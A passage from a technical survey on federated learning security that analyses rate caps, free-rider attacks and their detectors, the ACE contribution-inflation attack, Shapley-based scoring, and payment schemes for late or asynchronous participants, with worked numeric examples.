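A cap on reports limits fast attackers, but it also limits honest participants with fast equipment. Suppose one of the eight honest participants is a hospital with a powerful server that reports four times an hour, as the two attackers do.

| Cap per participant | Honest updates per hour | Attackers' updates per hour | Attackers' share | Factor c, median |
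|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8 | 42% | 13.4 |
| 2 an hour | 9 | 4 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 1 an hour | 8 | 2 | 20% | 1.8 |

A cap of one update per hour discards three of the hospital's four updates, or 27 percent of all honest updates. For the same training time, the cap increases the main term of Dahan and Levy's bound by about 17 percent if nobody attacks, but nearly halves it if the two attackers are active. For a group this small, the protection seems worth the lost updates, unless the operator has good reason to trust every member.

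The hospital need not lose all of its extra work, because it could average its four gradients and send the result once an hour. The server would then get a less noisy update, though a later one. This simple cap is also milder than Kardam's frequency filter, which can force participants into a nearly fixed rotation. The cap does not disadvantage C, whose rare updates count for more when the fast participants send fewer.

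In a large phone network, even a loose cap on how often each device can report is enough to keep an attacker's share of the updates small. If honest phones report once a day and the server accepts up to one report an hour from each device, an attacker with 0.01 percent of the phones can send at most 0.24 percent of the updates. The server could also go back to random selection, putting each participant that has reported into a pool and drawing from it whenever it wants another update, but fast devices would then spend more time idle.

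Caps, random selection and Paul and colleagues' shorter steps all fail if one attacker can sign up under many names, as does Kardam's filter. In the hospital example, two attackers with four accounts each could send eight updates an hour without breaking the strictest cap.

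## Taking the model without training: free-riders and how they are detected

Free-riders leave the shared model intact because they want it for themselves. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, point out that groups with scarce medical or pharmaceutical data can produce commercially valuable models. Anyone who obtains such a model can also try to extract information about the data used to train it.

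Lin, Du and Liu (2019) were the first to study free-riding, in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. They suggest that some free-riders have no suitable data or don't want to expose their data, while others want to save computing time. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Anonymous and Selfish Free-rider Attacks in Federated Learning*, call free-riders "anonymous" if they lack data or computing power and "selfish" if they could train but choose not to.

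Selfish free-riders are harder to catch because they can train honestly whenever they expect a check. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, adds that an organisation may train at first and stop later because its budget, priorities or rivalries may change during a long collaboration. A contract between the organisations does not show whether the promised training takes place.

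### What free-riders send

Most known kinds of false update use only models the server has already sent out. In the table, the one-parameter model has just moved from 8.67 to 9, its best value is 10, and the learning rate is 0.25.

| Kind of update | How the participant makes it | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update | Trains on its data | about −1 |
| Unchanged model | Returns what it received | 0 |
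| Unchanged model with noise | Adds small random changes | for example 0.2 |
| Random values | Draws every number from a range typical of honest updates | for example 0.7 |
| Difference between two received models | Subtracts the newer model from the older one | −0.33 |
| The same difference with noise | Adds small random changes | for example −0.4 |

The server can easily recognise a free-rider that returns the model unchanged. A free-rider that submits the difference between two successive global models is harder to detect, because that difference equals the average of everyone's previous updates, multiplied by the learning rate, and so points in the same direction as the latest honest training. A defence that looks for outliers would sooner reject the clinic with unusual data, whose honest update here is −5, than the free-rider. Adding noise stops several free-riders from sending identical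 updates.

### Training still converges, but more slowly

Fraboni and colleagues proved that synchronous averaging reaches the same model in expectation with or without free-riders who return the model they received, even if they add noise to it. The proof treats each honest participant's loss as quadratic and assumes that training without free-riders would converge.

Free-riders dilute honest participants' updates. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and everyone declares the same amount of data. In every round, five honest participants each move their copy of the parameter a quarter of the way towards 10, while free-riders return theirs unchanged.

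| Free-riders | Share of participants | Distance covered per round | Rounds to reach 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | about 8 |
| 1 | 17% | 21% | about 10 |
| 5 | 50% | 12.5% | about 17 |
| 45 | 90% | 2.5% | about 91 |

Random noise in training also makes the final model differ somewhat from the one that honest participants would have trained alone. Fraboni and colleagues conclude that the variance of this difference always grows with the amount of data the free-riders declare, but their formula does not quite support that. If honest participants train thoroughly in each round, the variance is proportional to

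(1 + (1 − s)²) / (1 − s²)

where s is the free-riders' share of the declared data. This is 2 without free-riders, 1.67 when they declare half of the data and 5.3 when they declare 90 percent. It exceeds its starting value only when their share is above two thirds. Noise added as a disguise increases the variance further, unless the free-riders reduce it over time.

Fraboni and colleagues ran experiments on image data and the works of Shakespeare, with the same numbers of participants as in the table. Five free-riders slowed training only slightly. With 45 free-riders, the loss was still far from its minimum when training ended, but the Shakespeare model was about as accurate as models trained by honest participants alone. This is because honest training reaches that accuracy early and then hardly improves it.

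Free-riding harms training differently when the server is asynchronous. None of these studies tested this, but it follows from the update rule. An unchanged model that arrives alone doesn't dilute other updates, but it raises the version number, which makes the other clients' updates staler. In the earlier example, A and B report in turn and their updates keep a weight of 0.71. If a free-rider reports after each of them, their staleness rises from 1 to 3 and the weight falls to 0.5. C, who missed eight versions, now misses 16, and its update keeps 0.24 of its weight instead of 0.33. With a buffer, free-riders dilute the average again, and because they skip training, they can fill more than their share of the buffer.

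### Looking for unusual updates

Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, uses a neural network to compress each update and then reconstruct it. The detector combines the compressed update, the reconstruction error and the standard deviation of the update's values, and flags participants for whom this combination is rare.

They tested STD-DAGMM on handwritten digits with 100 participants, including one free-rider. A plain reconstruction test missed a free-rider who sent random values from too narrow a range, because the update was so easy to reproduce that it had the smallest error of all. A version without the standard deviation missed a free-rider who sent the difference between two models when the learning rate was 0.3, because that difference was then much smaller than honest updates. STD-DAGMM caught the lone free-rider in every test, including one with noisy differences. It also caught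 a free-rider who sent plain differences when most honest participants held images of only one digit.

With 20 free-riders sending noisy differences, no threshold separated them completely from the honest participants. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) later reported worse results for STD-DAGMM. With 40 free-riders among 100 participants, its F1 score was 0.05 or less against all three kinds of false update tested. The F1 score combines the share of accused participants who are guilty with the share of guilty participants who are accused, and a perfect score is 1.

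### Recording how weights change

A free-rider can imitate a trained model more easily than it can imitate the training process. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that each participant send a record of its training along with its model. For each weight in the next-to-last layer, the record gives the number of training steps in which that weight changed by more than the layer's average. If a weight changes by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in three steps, and the layer's average change is 0.2 in each step, its count is 2.

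WEF-Defense adds up each participant's records over all rounds and computes a deviation score from how that total differs from everyone else's. The server flags anyone whose score is within 0.05 of the highest. It then maintains two models, one built from the flagged participants' updates and one from the rest, and sends each group its own model. Because someone always has the highest score, WEF-Defense, like AsyncFilter, flags at least one participant even when nobody is cheating.

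Chen and colleagues measured the best accuracy that free-riders could obtain in tests with ten participants and five datasets. When three participants free-rode by sending the difference between two models and the data were unevenly distributed, the defence cut their accuracy from 98.5 to 13.9 percent on digits and from 85 to 20 percent on CIFAR-10. The server identified these free-riders in the third round and cruder ones in the first. The defence was weaker on a bank's marketing data when all participants had similar records. Free-riders still got a model with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, probably because they received the shared model before the server caught them.

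The method also worked when nine of the ten participants were free-riders, though with only one honest participant there was no real collaboration to protect. In another test, free-riders gained little by forging their records with noise added at each step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that honest participants with poor data are harder to tell from free-riders.

Nakamura showed that free-riders can defeat WEF-Defense by training honestly for two rounds and then stopping, because their early records continue to count in their favour. With three such free-riders among ten participants, the F1 score on digits was between 0.17 and 0.41, depending on the false update and the spread of the data. Using only the current round's record helped in many cases, but usually not when free-riders sent the difference between two models.

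### Simulating the free-rider

Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, uses the fact that the server also has the models from which free-riders build these differences. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the record that a participant would send if it copied the difference between the last two shared models.
2. It scores each participant's record by its similarity to this fake and by its deviation from the other participants' records.
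3. It divides the participants into two groups according to both scores, or keeps them together if there is no clear division.
4. It accuses the more unusual group only if at least half of its members exceed the threshold for one of the scores.

In the main tests, one of ten participants stopped training after the second round. The table compares the F1 scores, with uneven data, of S2-WEF and the version of WEF-Defense that uses only the current record. In the last two columns, the free-rider builds its false update in small noisy steps so that its record looks more like real training.

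| Dataset | WEF-Defense, model difference | S2-WEF, model difference | WEF-Defense, small steps | S2-WEF, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Income records | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

S2-WEF scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. It scored 0.86 in the remaining one, which used income records with uneven data. In one of the five runs in that setting, an honest participant's record happened to resemble the simulated fake, and the server flagged the participant as a free-rider.

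False accusations are more common when there are no free-riders. In that case, S2-WEF flagged 8.8 percent of honest reports on the income records and 9.7 percent on CIFAR-10, or about one of the ten participants in each round. If a server withheld payment for flagged reports, honest participants would lose nearly a tenth of their pay.

The method assumes that free-riders are a minority. Nakamura also warns that a participant could behave honestly at first, learn what its real records look like, and forge similar ones later. Choosing the recorded layer at random would make this harder. S2-WEF leaves an accused participant's update out of the average but still sends the participant the shared model, which is a free-rider's main reward.

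### Looking for traces of real data

Recasens and colleagues use privacy attacks to detect free-riders. These attacks are designed to infer from a model or an update what data a participant used. If an attack finds no trace of data, the participant may not have trained at all.

Two of the four tests in FRIDA use "canaries", 100 examples that the server gives all participants to train on in addition to their own data. The loss test checks how well each returned model performs on the canaries. The cosine test checks whether a participant's update points more towards the canaries than towards similar examples the participant never received. The other two tests use the update to estimate how common each class is in the participant's data. The consistency test compares this estimate with the one from the previous round, and the diversity test checks whether the estimate is just a blend of the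 group's average and an even spread.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting a false update that free-riders scaled to resemble honest ones. The last column is for a simple check of the update's length.

| Setting | Loss | Cosine | Consistency | Diversity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 free-rider of 8, similar data | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 8, very uneven data | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
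| CIFAR-100, 1 of 8, very uneven data | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100, similar data | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 40 of 100, similar data | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Most of the tests performed much worse when the data was very uneven, and the diversity test handled it best. The cosine test did best with 100 participants because it evaluates each one separately, so additional free-riders cannot shift the standard of comparison. The other tests flag anyone more than one standard deviation from the group's average. If nobody cheated and the scores followed a normal distribution, this rule would wrongly flag about a third of the participants.

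A free-rider who trains only on the canaries passes the cosine test, though the loss test still catches them. Training on 100 images takes little effort, so the cosine test, the best one for large groups, offers little protection against selfish free-riders. When honest participants added privacy noise to their updates, the cosine test's score fell to about 0.2. The diversity test scored only between 0.16 and 0.39 against noisy model differences, although Recasens and colleagues describe the two tests without canaries as robust to privacy noise.

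### Telling free-riders from participants with rare data

Scoring updates by their similarity to the average is unfair to a participant with rare data, and it rewards a free-rider who copies the average. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this by measuring what each participant's model has learned.

*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CELM. To assess a participant on a class, the server starts from random noise and adjusts an artificial image until the participant's model responds as strongly as possible for that class. A strong response suggests that the model has learned the class from real examples. The server divides the credit for each class among participants according to their models' responses, so the only participant with examples of a rare class can earn nearly all the credit for it.

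But CELM measures contributions only in the first 5 percent of rounds and then freezes the scores. Nakamura's free-riders, who train honestly at the start, could therefore keep their credit for the remaining 95 percent. An honest participant who was offline during those first rounds would have no score. CELM's design also excludes participants who actively try to corrupt training.

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly an update's changes to the final layer are spread across the classes. A participant with many classes tends to score high, but so would random noise, because it spreads evenly in all directions. A specialist with one rare class would score low. The paper's fuller method, SpectralFuse, also uses the update's agreement with the group's update. This should expose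 random noise, but it brings back some of the bias towards the average.

### Detection without a common round

The detection methods above assume that every client starts each round from the same model. Their original evaluations did not include asynchronous servers, so how well they would work there can only be inferred.

The closest evidence is a test by Lin and colleagues in which participants joined only some of the rounds. Free-riders then had to subtract models that were several rounds apart, which made their updates conspicuously large. The detector caught all 20 free-riders in each of the four rounds checked. But the honest participants always trained from the newest model, and on an asynchronous server, late honest updates are large as well. In the one-parameter example, a free-rider who holds versions 0 and 8 sends 0 − 9 = −9, while C, who is honest but late, sends −10. The free-rider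 could also divide its −9 by the eight versions in between and send −1.1, which looks like a fresh honest update.

WEF-Defense could mistake C for a free-rider because it accumulates counts across rounds. If C took part in 10 of 50 rounds, its counts would be about a fifth of everyone else's, as if it had hardly trained. The server might then move C to the worse model it gives suspects, and C's next update would start from there. S2-WEF avoids this by scoring each round separately.

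S2-WEF's simulation should also adapt well to asynchronous learning, because the server knows which versions it has sent to each participant and could compute a separate fake for each one. The thresholds are harder to adapt because they depend on the median of a group. A server that judges reports one at a time would have to compare each with recent reports instead.

FRIDA's cosine test needs the fewest changes, since it doesn't compare participants with one another. The server would have to keep old models and their canaries in case C delivered its work weeks later. The loss test would probably flag late work as cheating, because an outdated model does worse on the canaries even if the participant trained on them. Ordinary secure aggregation would prevent the server from using any of these methods.

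### When an honest participant has little to add

Suppose C reconnects, downloads the current model with the parameter at 9, and trains on the little data it has collected since it left. If the best value for that data is 9.05, C's honest update is −0.05. A free-rider can send the same number by adding a little noise to the model and returning it. C's update would also be small if its battery allowed only a few training steps, or if the model already fit C's data well.

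No experiment in these studies included such a participant, but the test designs suggest the likely results for C. Its weight record should still show real training, which would make S2-WEF less likely to flag it. But if C trains on 100 of FRIDA's canaries and only a handful of its own examples, its update comes mostly from the canaries, like that of a free-rider who trains only on canaries. The loss test catches that free-rider, so it might also flag C.

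A small update may deserve little pay whoever sends it, but it is not evidence of fraud or a reason to deny C the current model or payment for earlier work. A server could let participants declare that they have nothing new to contribute, but free-riders would then declare the same and get the model for free unless the operator charged for it.

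## Inflating one's measured contribution: the ACE attack

A server that pays participants according to what they add to the model has to measure each one's contribution, a step called contribution evaluation. A dishonest participant can raise their score instead of improving the model. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first model poisoning attack on contribution evaluation. Under the attack, the model stays about as accurate as before and sometimes improves.

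### How servers score contributions

Suppose A and B are hospitals with similar patients, and C is a clinic with unusual ones. The server tests models on its own examples, where guessing gives 10 percent accuracy.

| Who trains | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| A alone, or B alone | 60 |
| C alone | 40 |
| A and B | 64 |
| C with either A or B | 80 |
| All three | 83 |

A participant's leave-one-out score is the accuracy of the whole group minus its accuracy without that participant. C gets 83 − 64 = 19, while A and B get 3 each because either can stand in for the other. The three scores add up to 25, although the group raised accuracy by 73 points.

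The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, accounts for this overlap. It credits each participant with the improvement it brings when participants join one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 4 | 19 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 50 | 19 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 50 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 3 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 40 | 30 |
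| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 25 | 23 |

The credits now add up to 73. The Shapley value is the only rule that always shares out the whole gain, gives equal contributors equal credit, gives nothing to those who add nothing, and gives each contributor the sum of its separate credits when the server adds two performance measures together.

*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) suggests that such properties matter because a participant might cheat by joining under several names, but they don't prevent this. If only A and C take part, A's value is 45 and C's is 25. If A signs up twice with the same data, its two accounts get 46.7 in total and C gets 23.3.

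Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because n participants form 2^n groups. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) calls the calculation intractable beyond 20 participants, who already form over a million groups. FedSV avoids retraining a model for every group by combining the updates the server receives in each round in every possible way and testing the results. GTG-Shapley samples only some of the orders in which participants' updates can be added, and skips rounds in which the model barely improved.

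Ordinary secure aggregation rules these methods out. Participants could still compute their own leave-one-out scores by subtracting their update from the shared model, but *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that selfish participants could then report false scores.

Some scores take less computation because they don't evaluate groups of participants. CFFL tests each participant's model on the server's examples. RFFL uses the cosine of the angle between an update and the combined update to measure how closely their directions match, and GDR uses a similar comparison to approximate the Shapley value. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025) multiplies the cosine by the update's length, so making an update longer can also raise its score.

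### The score rewards a good forecast

The server sends every new version of the model to the participants, and the combined update usually changes direction gradually, so a participant can roughly predict the next update from past versions. In ACE, the attacker sends this prediction instead of the result of training on its own poor data. The free-riders described earlier mostly repeat the last update, whereas ACE tries to match the next one.

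Suppose a model has two parameters, and the server pays by similarity to the average update, here (0.775, 0.325).

| Participant | Update | Cosine with the average | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1, 0.3) | 0.99 | 28.6% |
| B, honest | (1, −0.2) | 0.83 | 23.8% |
| C, honest, unusual data | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.66 | 18.9% |
| Attacker, forecast only | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.00 | 28.7% |

The attacker earns the most without training. C earns the least, although it supplies most of the movement in the second parameter.

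A forecast can also score well when contributions are measured on test data. The next shared model draws on everyone's data, so a model that resembles it will usually be more accurate than one trained only on the attacker's few or one-sided examples.

### How much the attacker gained

Xu and colleagues attacked FedSV, leave-one-out, CFFL, GDR and RFFL on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In most tests, the attacker was the one participant out of ten that would have scored lowest if everyone had been honest. It knew which scoring method the server used, but not the server's test data or the other participants' updates. It could still raise its score when it didn't know the method and guessed wrongly.

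The table gives the attacker's percentage share of all measured contributions on CIFAR-10, first with honest training and then with ACE. An equal share would be 10 percent.

| Scoring method | Even data | Uneven amounts of data | Uneven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | 9.2 → 15.1 | −2.4 → 13.7 | −39.2 → 11.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 5.1 → 23.1 | −13.6 → 17.4 | unclear |
| CFFL | 9.9 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 10.6 | 7.9 → 11.5 |
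| RFFL | 9.6 → 19.2 | 4.5 → 19.6 | 9.6 → 18.9 |

The paper's leave-one-out figures for uneven classes are identical to FedSV's, which is probably a copying error.

An attacker's rise in rank can overstate how much more money it receives. Under CFFL with even data, the attacker rose from last place to first, but its share grew by only 0.6 percentage points because all ten models were about equally accurate. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) offers a better measure, which divides the cheats' total score with manipulation by their total without it. For the shares in the table, this ratio is 1.06 for CFFL with even data and 4.4 for RFFL with uneven amounts of data. RFFL may be easier to exploit because it also gives high scorers more weight in the combined update, which then resembles their updates even more.

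The negative scores are themselves a problem because they belong to a participant who trained honestly. In the case of −39.2 percent, the participant's only shortcoming was having images from just six of the ten classes. A server that paid strictly by FedSV would charge this participant for its work, which gives even an honest organisation a reason to cheat.

ACE did little harm to the model. With uneven classes on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 56.3 to 57.6 percent under FedSV and from 50.0 to 52.5 percent under CFFL, because the forecast reflected better data than the attacker's own. The largest loss compared with honest training was 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 1 percent that Xu and colleagues give as the worst case. This holds only while enough other clients train, because a forecast adds no new information.

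Cheating also saved a great deal of work. On CIFAR-10, a forecast took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for training.

### Why the countermeasures did worse than chance

Xu and colleagues tried six ways of finding the attacker on CIFAR-10, and told the server how many malicious updates to expect:

- MultiKrum, which here flags the update furthest from the others;
- the trimmed mean, adapted to flag whoever most often has extreme values;
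- FABA, which flags the update furthest from the average;
- Sniper, which keeps the largest group of updates that are all close to one another;
- FoolsGold, which flags participants whose past updates are suspiciously alike;
- random guessing.

Random guessing did better than all of the defences, finding one attacker among ten participants in 10 percent of rounds. MultiKrum never found the attacker in more than one of the 60 rounds, so it accused an honest participant in at least 59. The trimmed mean and FABA did no better, Sniper found the attacker in at most two rounds, and FoolsGold never found it.

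These results follow from the attack's aim. Four of the five real defences look for updates that are far from the rest, and ACE's update is close to the centre. FoolsGold looks for participants that are too similar to each other, but there was only one attacker.

Checks for damage to the model would probably fail too. A good forecast of honest training should agree with the references that Zeno++ and AFLGuard use, and removing the attacker's update would not make the model noticeably better.

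The server knows every version of the model the attacker has seen, so it could compute the forecast itself and look for participants who send something very similar, much as Nakamura's S2-WEF simulates simpler fakes. But an honest participant with typical data would also send something close to the forecast. Xu and colleagues did not test a defence of this kind.

### Shapley values under attack and as a defence

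Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested two attacks on leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley with five participants. One raised the attacker's own score, and the other lowered a chosen rival's. Both worked, but the attacker could see everyone else's updates before sending its own. It also needed the server's whole test set to raise its own score, though 1 to 3 percent of the set was enough to lower a rival's. ACE needs neither the other participants' updates nor the test set. Pejo and colleagues write that ACE had been tried only on a simple cosine score, but it had also been tested on FedSV and leave-one-out.

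Their tests without attackers raise a more basic doubt. They gave five participants similar CIFAR-10 images and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. A good score should fall from left to right:

| Labels replaced at random | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-Shapley, share of contribution (%) | 20.3 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| Cosine-based score, share (%) | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 17.3 |

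The approximate Shapley value did not separate good data from useless data, and its scores varied by several points between runs. The cosine-based score ranked the participants correctly but gave 17.3 percent to the one whose labels were all random. Choosing between them is difficult for an operator, because the kind of score that worked better with honest participants is also the kind that ACE exploits most directly.

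Chen and Li (2026) report that disguised updates that add nothing real can still receive about 15 to 20 percent of the measured contribution under common scoring methods. How unfair this is depends on the number of participants, since 20 percent is an equal share among five but twice an equal share among ten.

Other researchers use contribution scores to defend the model. Jin (2023), in *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, proposes SVRFL, which uses Shapley values to counter both poisoning and free-riding. The server keeps a running score for each participant and combines only updates from participants with positive scores, which excludes those whose updates make the model worse.

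Jin found that free-riders' Shapley values were generally higher than those of honest participants, so free-riders need a separate test. Their nearly empty updates keep the average close to the current model, which dampens the disagreements between honest participants with different data. SVRFL therefore divides the magnitude of each participant's Shapley value by 1 − cos(participant's model, shared model). If a participant returns a nearly unchanged model, the divisor is close to zero and the result is very large. The server sorts the results into two clusters and flags the participants in the higher one as free-riders if its centre is more than 50 times the other's.

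In tests with 20 participants, six of them malicious, SVRFL detected every free-rider and flagged no honest participants when everyone reported in each round. RFFL also detected every free-rider, but on CIFAR-10 about two thirds of the participants it flagged were honest. When only 30 percent of participants reported per round, 12.5 percent of SVRFL's detections on CIFAR-10 were false positives. Under the sign-flipping and LIE poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, SVRFL reached 73.2 and 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 10.6 and 56.5 percent for plain averaging. FLTrust did about as well as SVRFL, with 72.7 and 73.7 percent.

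The test depends on free-riders sending very small updates, as Jin's did. ACE's forecast is about as long as a normal update, so it would probably not stand out. An honest participant who returns with little new data might stand out instead. If an update is a tenth as long as usual, the divisor shrinks about a hundredfold, which is enough to cross the threshold unless the Shapley value shrinks too. Each accusation lowers a participant's reputation by one point, and the server eventually expels participants whose reputation falls too low. Absence alone does not lower reputation, but a participant needs a positive reputation at the end to receive the finished model.

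*Secure-CHG* (2026) also builds a long-term reputation for each participant from an approximate Shapley value and uses it to weight updates. This reduces the effect of one bad round on an honest participant. But if a dishonest participant can inflate its Shapley value, the same smoothing would help it keep an undeserved reputation, which would give it more influence over the model.

### When updates arrive one at a time

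Xu and colleagues tested ACE only in synchronous training, and three of the five scoring methods they attacked need every participant to report in every round. They did test FedSV and leave-one-out with half the participants in each round. With CIFAR-10 data split evenly, the attacker's gain under FedSV fell from 6 to 3.3 percentage points. They say the forecast becomes less precise when fewer participants report, but the gain under leave-one-out rose from 18 to 25 points.

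Scoring participants by their similarity to the combined update stops working if the server applies each update on arrival, because the combined update is then the participant's own and everyone gets a perfect score. The server could compare each arriving update with recent changes to the model, but participants can work out those changes from the versions they receive. A fast attacker receives more versions than anyone else and should be able to predict the next change well, though a change that comes from one participant is harder to predict than an average.

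Leave-one-out becomes a measure of how much an update improves the model when it arrives, which depends heavily on timing. In the one-parameter model used earlier, suppose the loss is the squared distance from the best value, 10, and the learning rate is 0.25.

| Honest update | Parameter moves | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, fresh, at the start of training | 0 → 2.5 | 100 → 56.25 | +43.75 |
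| −1, fresh, late in training | 9 → 9.25 | 1 → 0.56 | +0.44 |
| C's −10 from version 0, arriving late at full weight | 9 → 11.5 | 1 → 2.25 | −1.25 |
| The same −10 at a third of its weight | 9 → 9.83 | 1 → 0.03 | +0.97 |

C did the same work in three of these rows. Its score is high if its connection holds, negative if its update arrives late and is applied at full weight, and slightly positive if the server gives the late update less weight. Nobody has cheated, but C's payment under this score would depend mostly on its network and the server's settings.

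In effect, scoring on arrival replaces the average over all joining orders with the single order that occurred. In the example of the two hospitals and the clinic, A's credit ranges from 3 to 50 depending on the order, and C's only from 19 to 30. Joining late therefore reduces credit most when someone else has already supplied similar data. C's unusual data give it some protection, though not necessarily when the score is approximate. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) found that participants who held rare classes got less credit than average early in training and only about average credit later, although they had more data.

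Buffering updates removes the effect of their order within each batch, but not the effect of their age. Suppose C's −10 arrives with three fresh updates of −1, and the server averages all four without discounting for age. With the parameter at 9, C's leave-one-out score is +0.53 and each fresh update scores −0.04, because C's oversized step already brings the model almost to its target. If the parameter is instead at 9.9 and the fresh updates are −0.1, C scores −0.29 and each of the others +0.27.

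Some methods adjust contribution scores for the age of an update. *Enhancing Convergence in Federated Learning* (2024) measures staleness by how far the model has moved since the participant's version. It then divides the smallest squared distance in the batch by the participant's own. If B trained from 8.67 and C from 0, and the parameter is now at 9, B gets 1 and C about 0.001. The usual discount would give C a third. *Integrating Staleness and Shapley Value Consistency for Efficient K-Asynchronous Federated Learning* combines an approximate Shapley value with staleness and how often each participant reports. Both methods use these measures to weight updates and train a better model, rather than to pay participants fairly for their work.

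The drop in scores over time is easier to correct. *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) rescales Shapley values within each round because improvements shrink as training goes on. An asynchronous server could do the same within each buffer or hour, so early reports no longer earn a hundred times as much as later ones.

The server must also decide how to count the time C was away. *Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023) describes two options. The server can add up a participant's scores, counting zero for every missed round, or average them over the rounds the participant attended. If A and C both earn 2 points in each round they attend, but A attends all 50 rounds and C only 10, their totals are 100 and 20 while their averages are equal. The average is the fairer guide to the quality of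 C's data after a long gap, because C's connection does not directly affect it. But paying by the average would give C as much for 10 rounds as A gets for 50, and a participant could stop working after one good score and keep that average.

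## Paying for late and interrupted work: contracts, download fees and OPTION

Training uses time and electricity whether or not the update arrives. If the server pays only for updates that arrive, participants bear the risk of unpaid work, and most of it falls on those with poor connections. Some payment schemes move part of this risk to the server. OPTION, published in 2026, also charges participants for downloading the model, so an honest participant with a bad connection can lose money as well as effort.

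### A menu of contracts

A server usually doesn't know how good each participant's data are. *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by offering participants a menu of contracts to choose from. Each contract pairs an amount of work (training passes multiplied by the number of examples) with a reward. The server sets the rewards so that no participant loses by taking part or gains by choosing a contract meant for a different level of data quality.

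In this menu, which uses invented numbers, participants with good data always pass the server's later check and get paid, while those with poor data pass half the time.

| Participant | Expected gain, small contract (work costs 1, reward 2) | Expected gain, large contract (work costs 3, reward 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | 0 | −1 |
| Good data | 1 | 1 |

The tie in the second row is deliberate, because the server pays no more than it must to make the large contract acceptable.

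Delay affects the menu because the server prefers work that finishes sooner. But the calculation gives every participant the same processor and the same connection, so the contracts make no allowance for a bad network. Actual lateness counts only afterwards, when the server scores each update:

score = reduction in loss × data quality × (rounds late + 1)^(−ε)

The tests use ε = 2, so an update eight rounds late keeps 1/81 of its score. The server compares participants of the same quality level and rejects anyone more than three standard deviations below the mean. If the mean and the median differ by more than 0.5, the threshold is one standard deviation instead. Rejected participants have no influence on the model and do not get "the final reward". Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether a participant rejected once loses one round's pay or the whole contract.

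Whether C gets paid under this rule depends on how many others at its level report in the same round. One very low score also widens the standard deviation, so that score can be more than three standard deviations below the mean only in a group of at least eleven. If C reports alone, it always passes. If the server rejects C, C also misses the new model, because only participants whose updates entered the last aggregation receive it. C then has to continue from its old version, and its next score is even lower.

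In tests on handwritten digits with 100 participants, this system reached 90.6 percent accuracy, compared with 89.3 percent without the incentive scheme. When 30 participants trained on partly false labels, accuracy was 90.0 percent with the scheme and 84.4 percent without it, and the server withheld pay from all 30. Yang and colleagues don't report how many honest participants the server refused to pay. Training took at most two seconds and each round lasted one second, so the tests included no long absences.

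### Giving slow participants more weight

Ma, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *FedStaleWeight*, treat influence over the model as the reward, since a participant with more influence gets a model that suits its data better. FedStaleWeight reverses the usual discount for lateness and weights each update by

buffer size × the participant's average staleness + 1

Suppose A and B each report four times for every report from C. The weights are then 2.25 for A and B and 9 for C, so each of C's reports counts four times as much as one of theirs, which exactly offsets C's lower frequency. In practice the balance is only approximate, because the server also scales the weights in each buffer to add up to 1.

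Fast participants might slow down on purpose to get the extra weight given to late updates. Ma and colleagues argue that they would not benefit, because a participant who reports less often takes part in fewer steps. By their formula, this holds only up to a speed of √(S/Q), where S is the sum of all the other participants' speeds and Q is the sum of 1/speed for the others in the same buffer. If nine others report once an hour and the buffer holds four updates, the limit is √(9/3), or about 1.7 reports an hour. A participant capable of four an hour would gain about 10 percent more influence by slowing down to that limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that rescaling the speeds removes the problem, but rescaling multiplies the speed and the limit by the same factor, so the problem remains. It matters mostly in small groups, because the limit rises with the number of participants.

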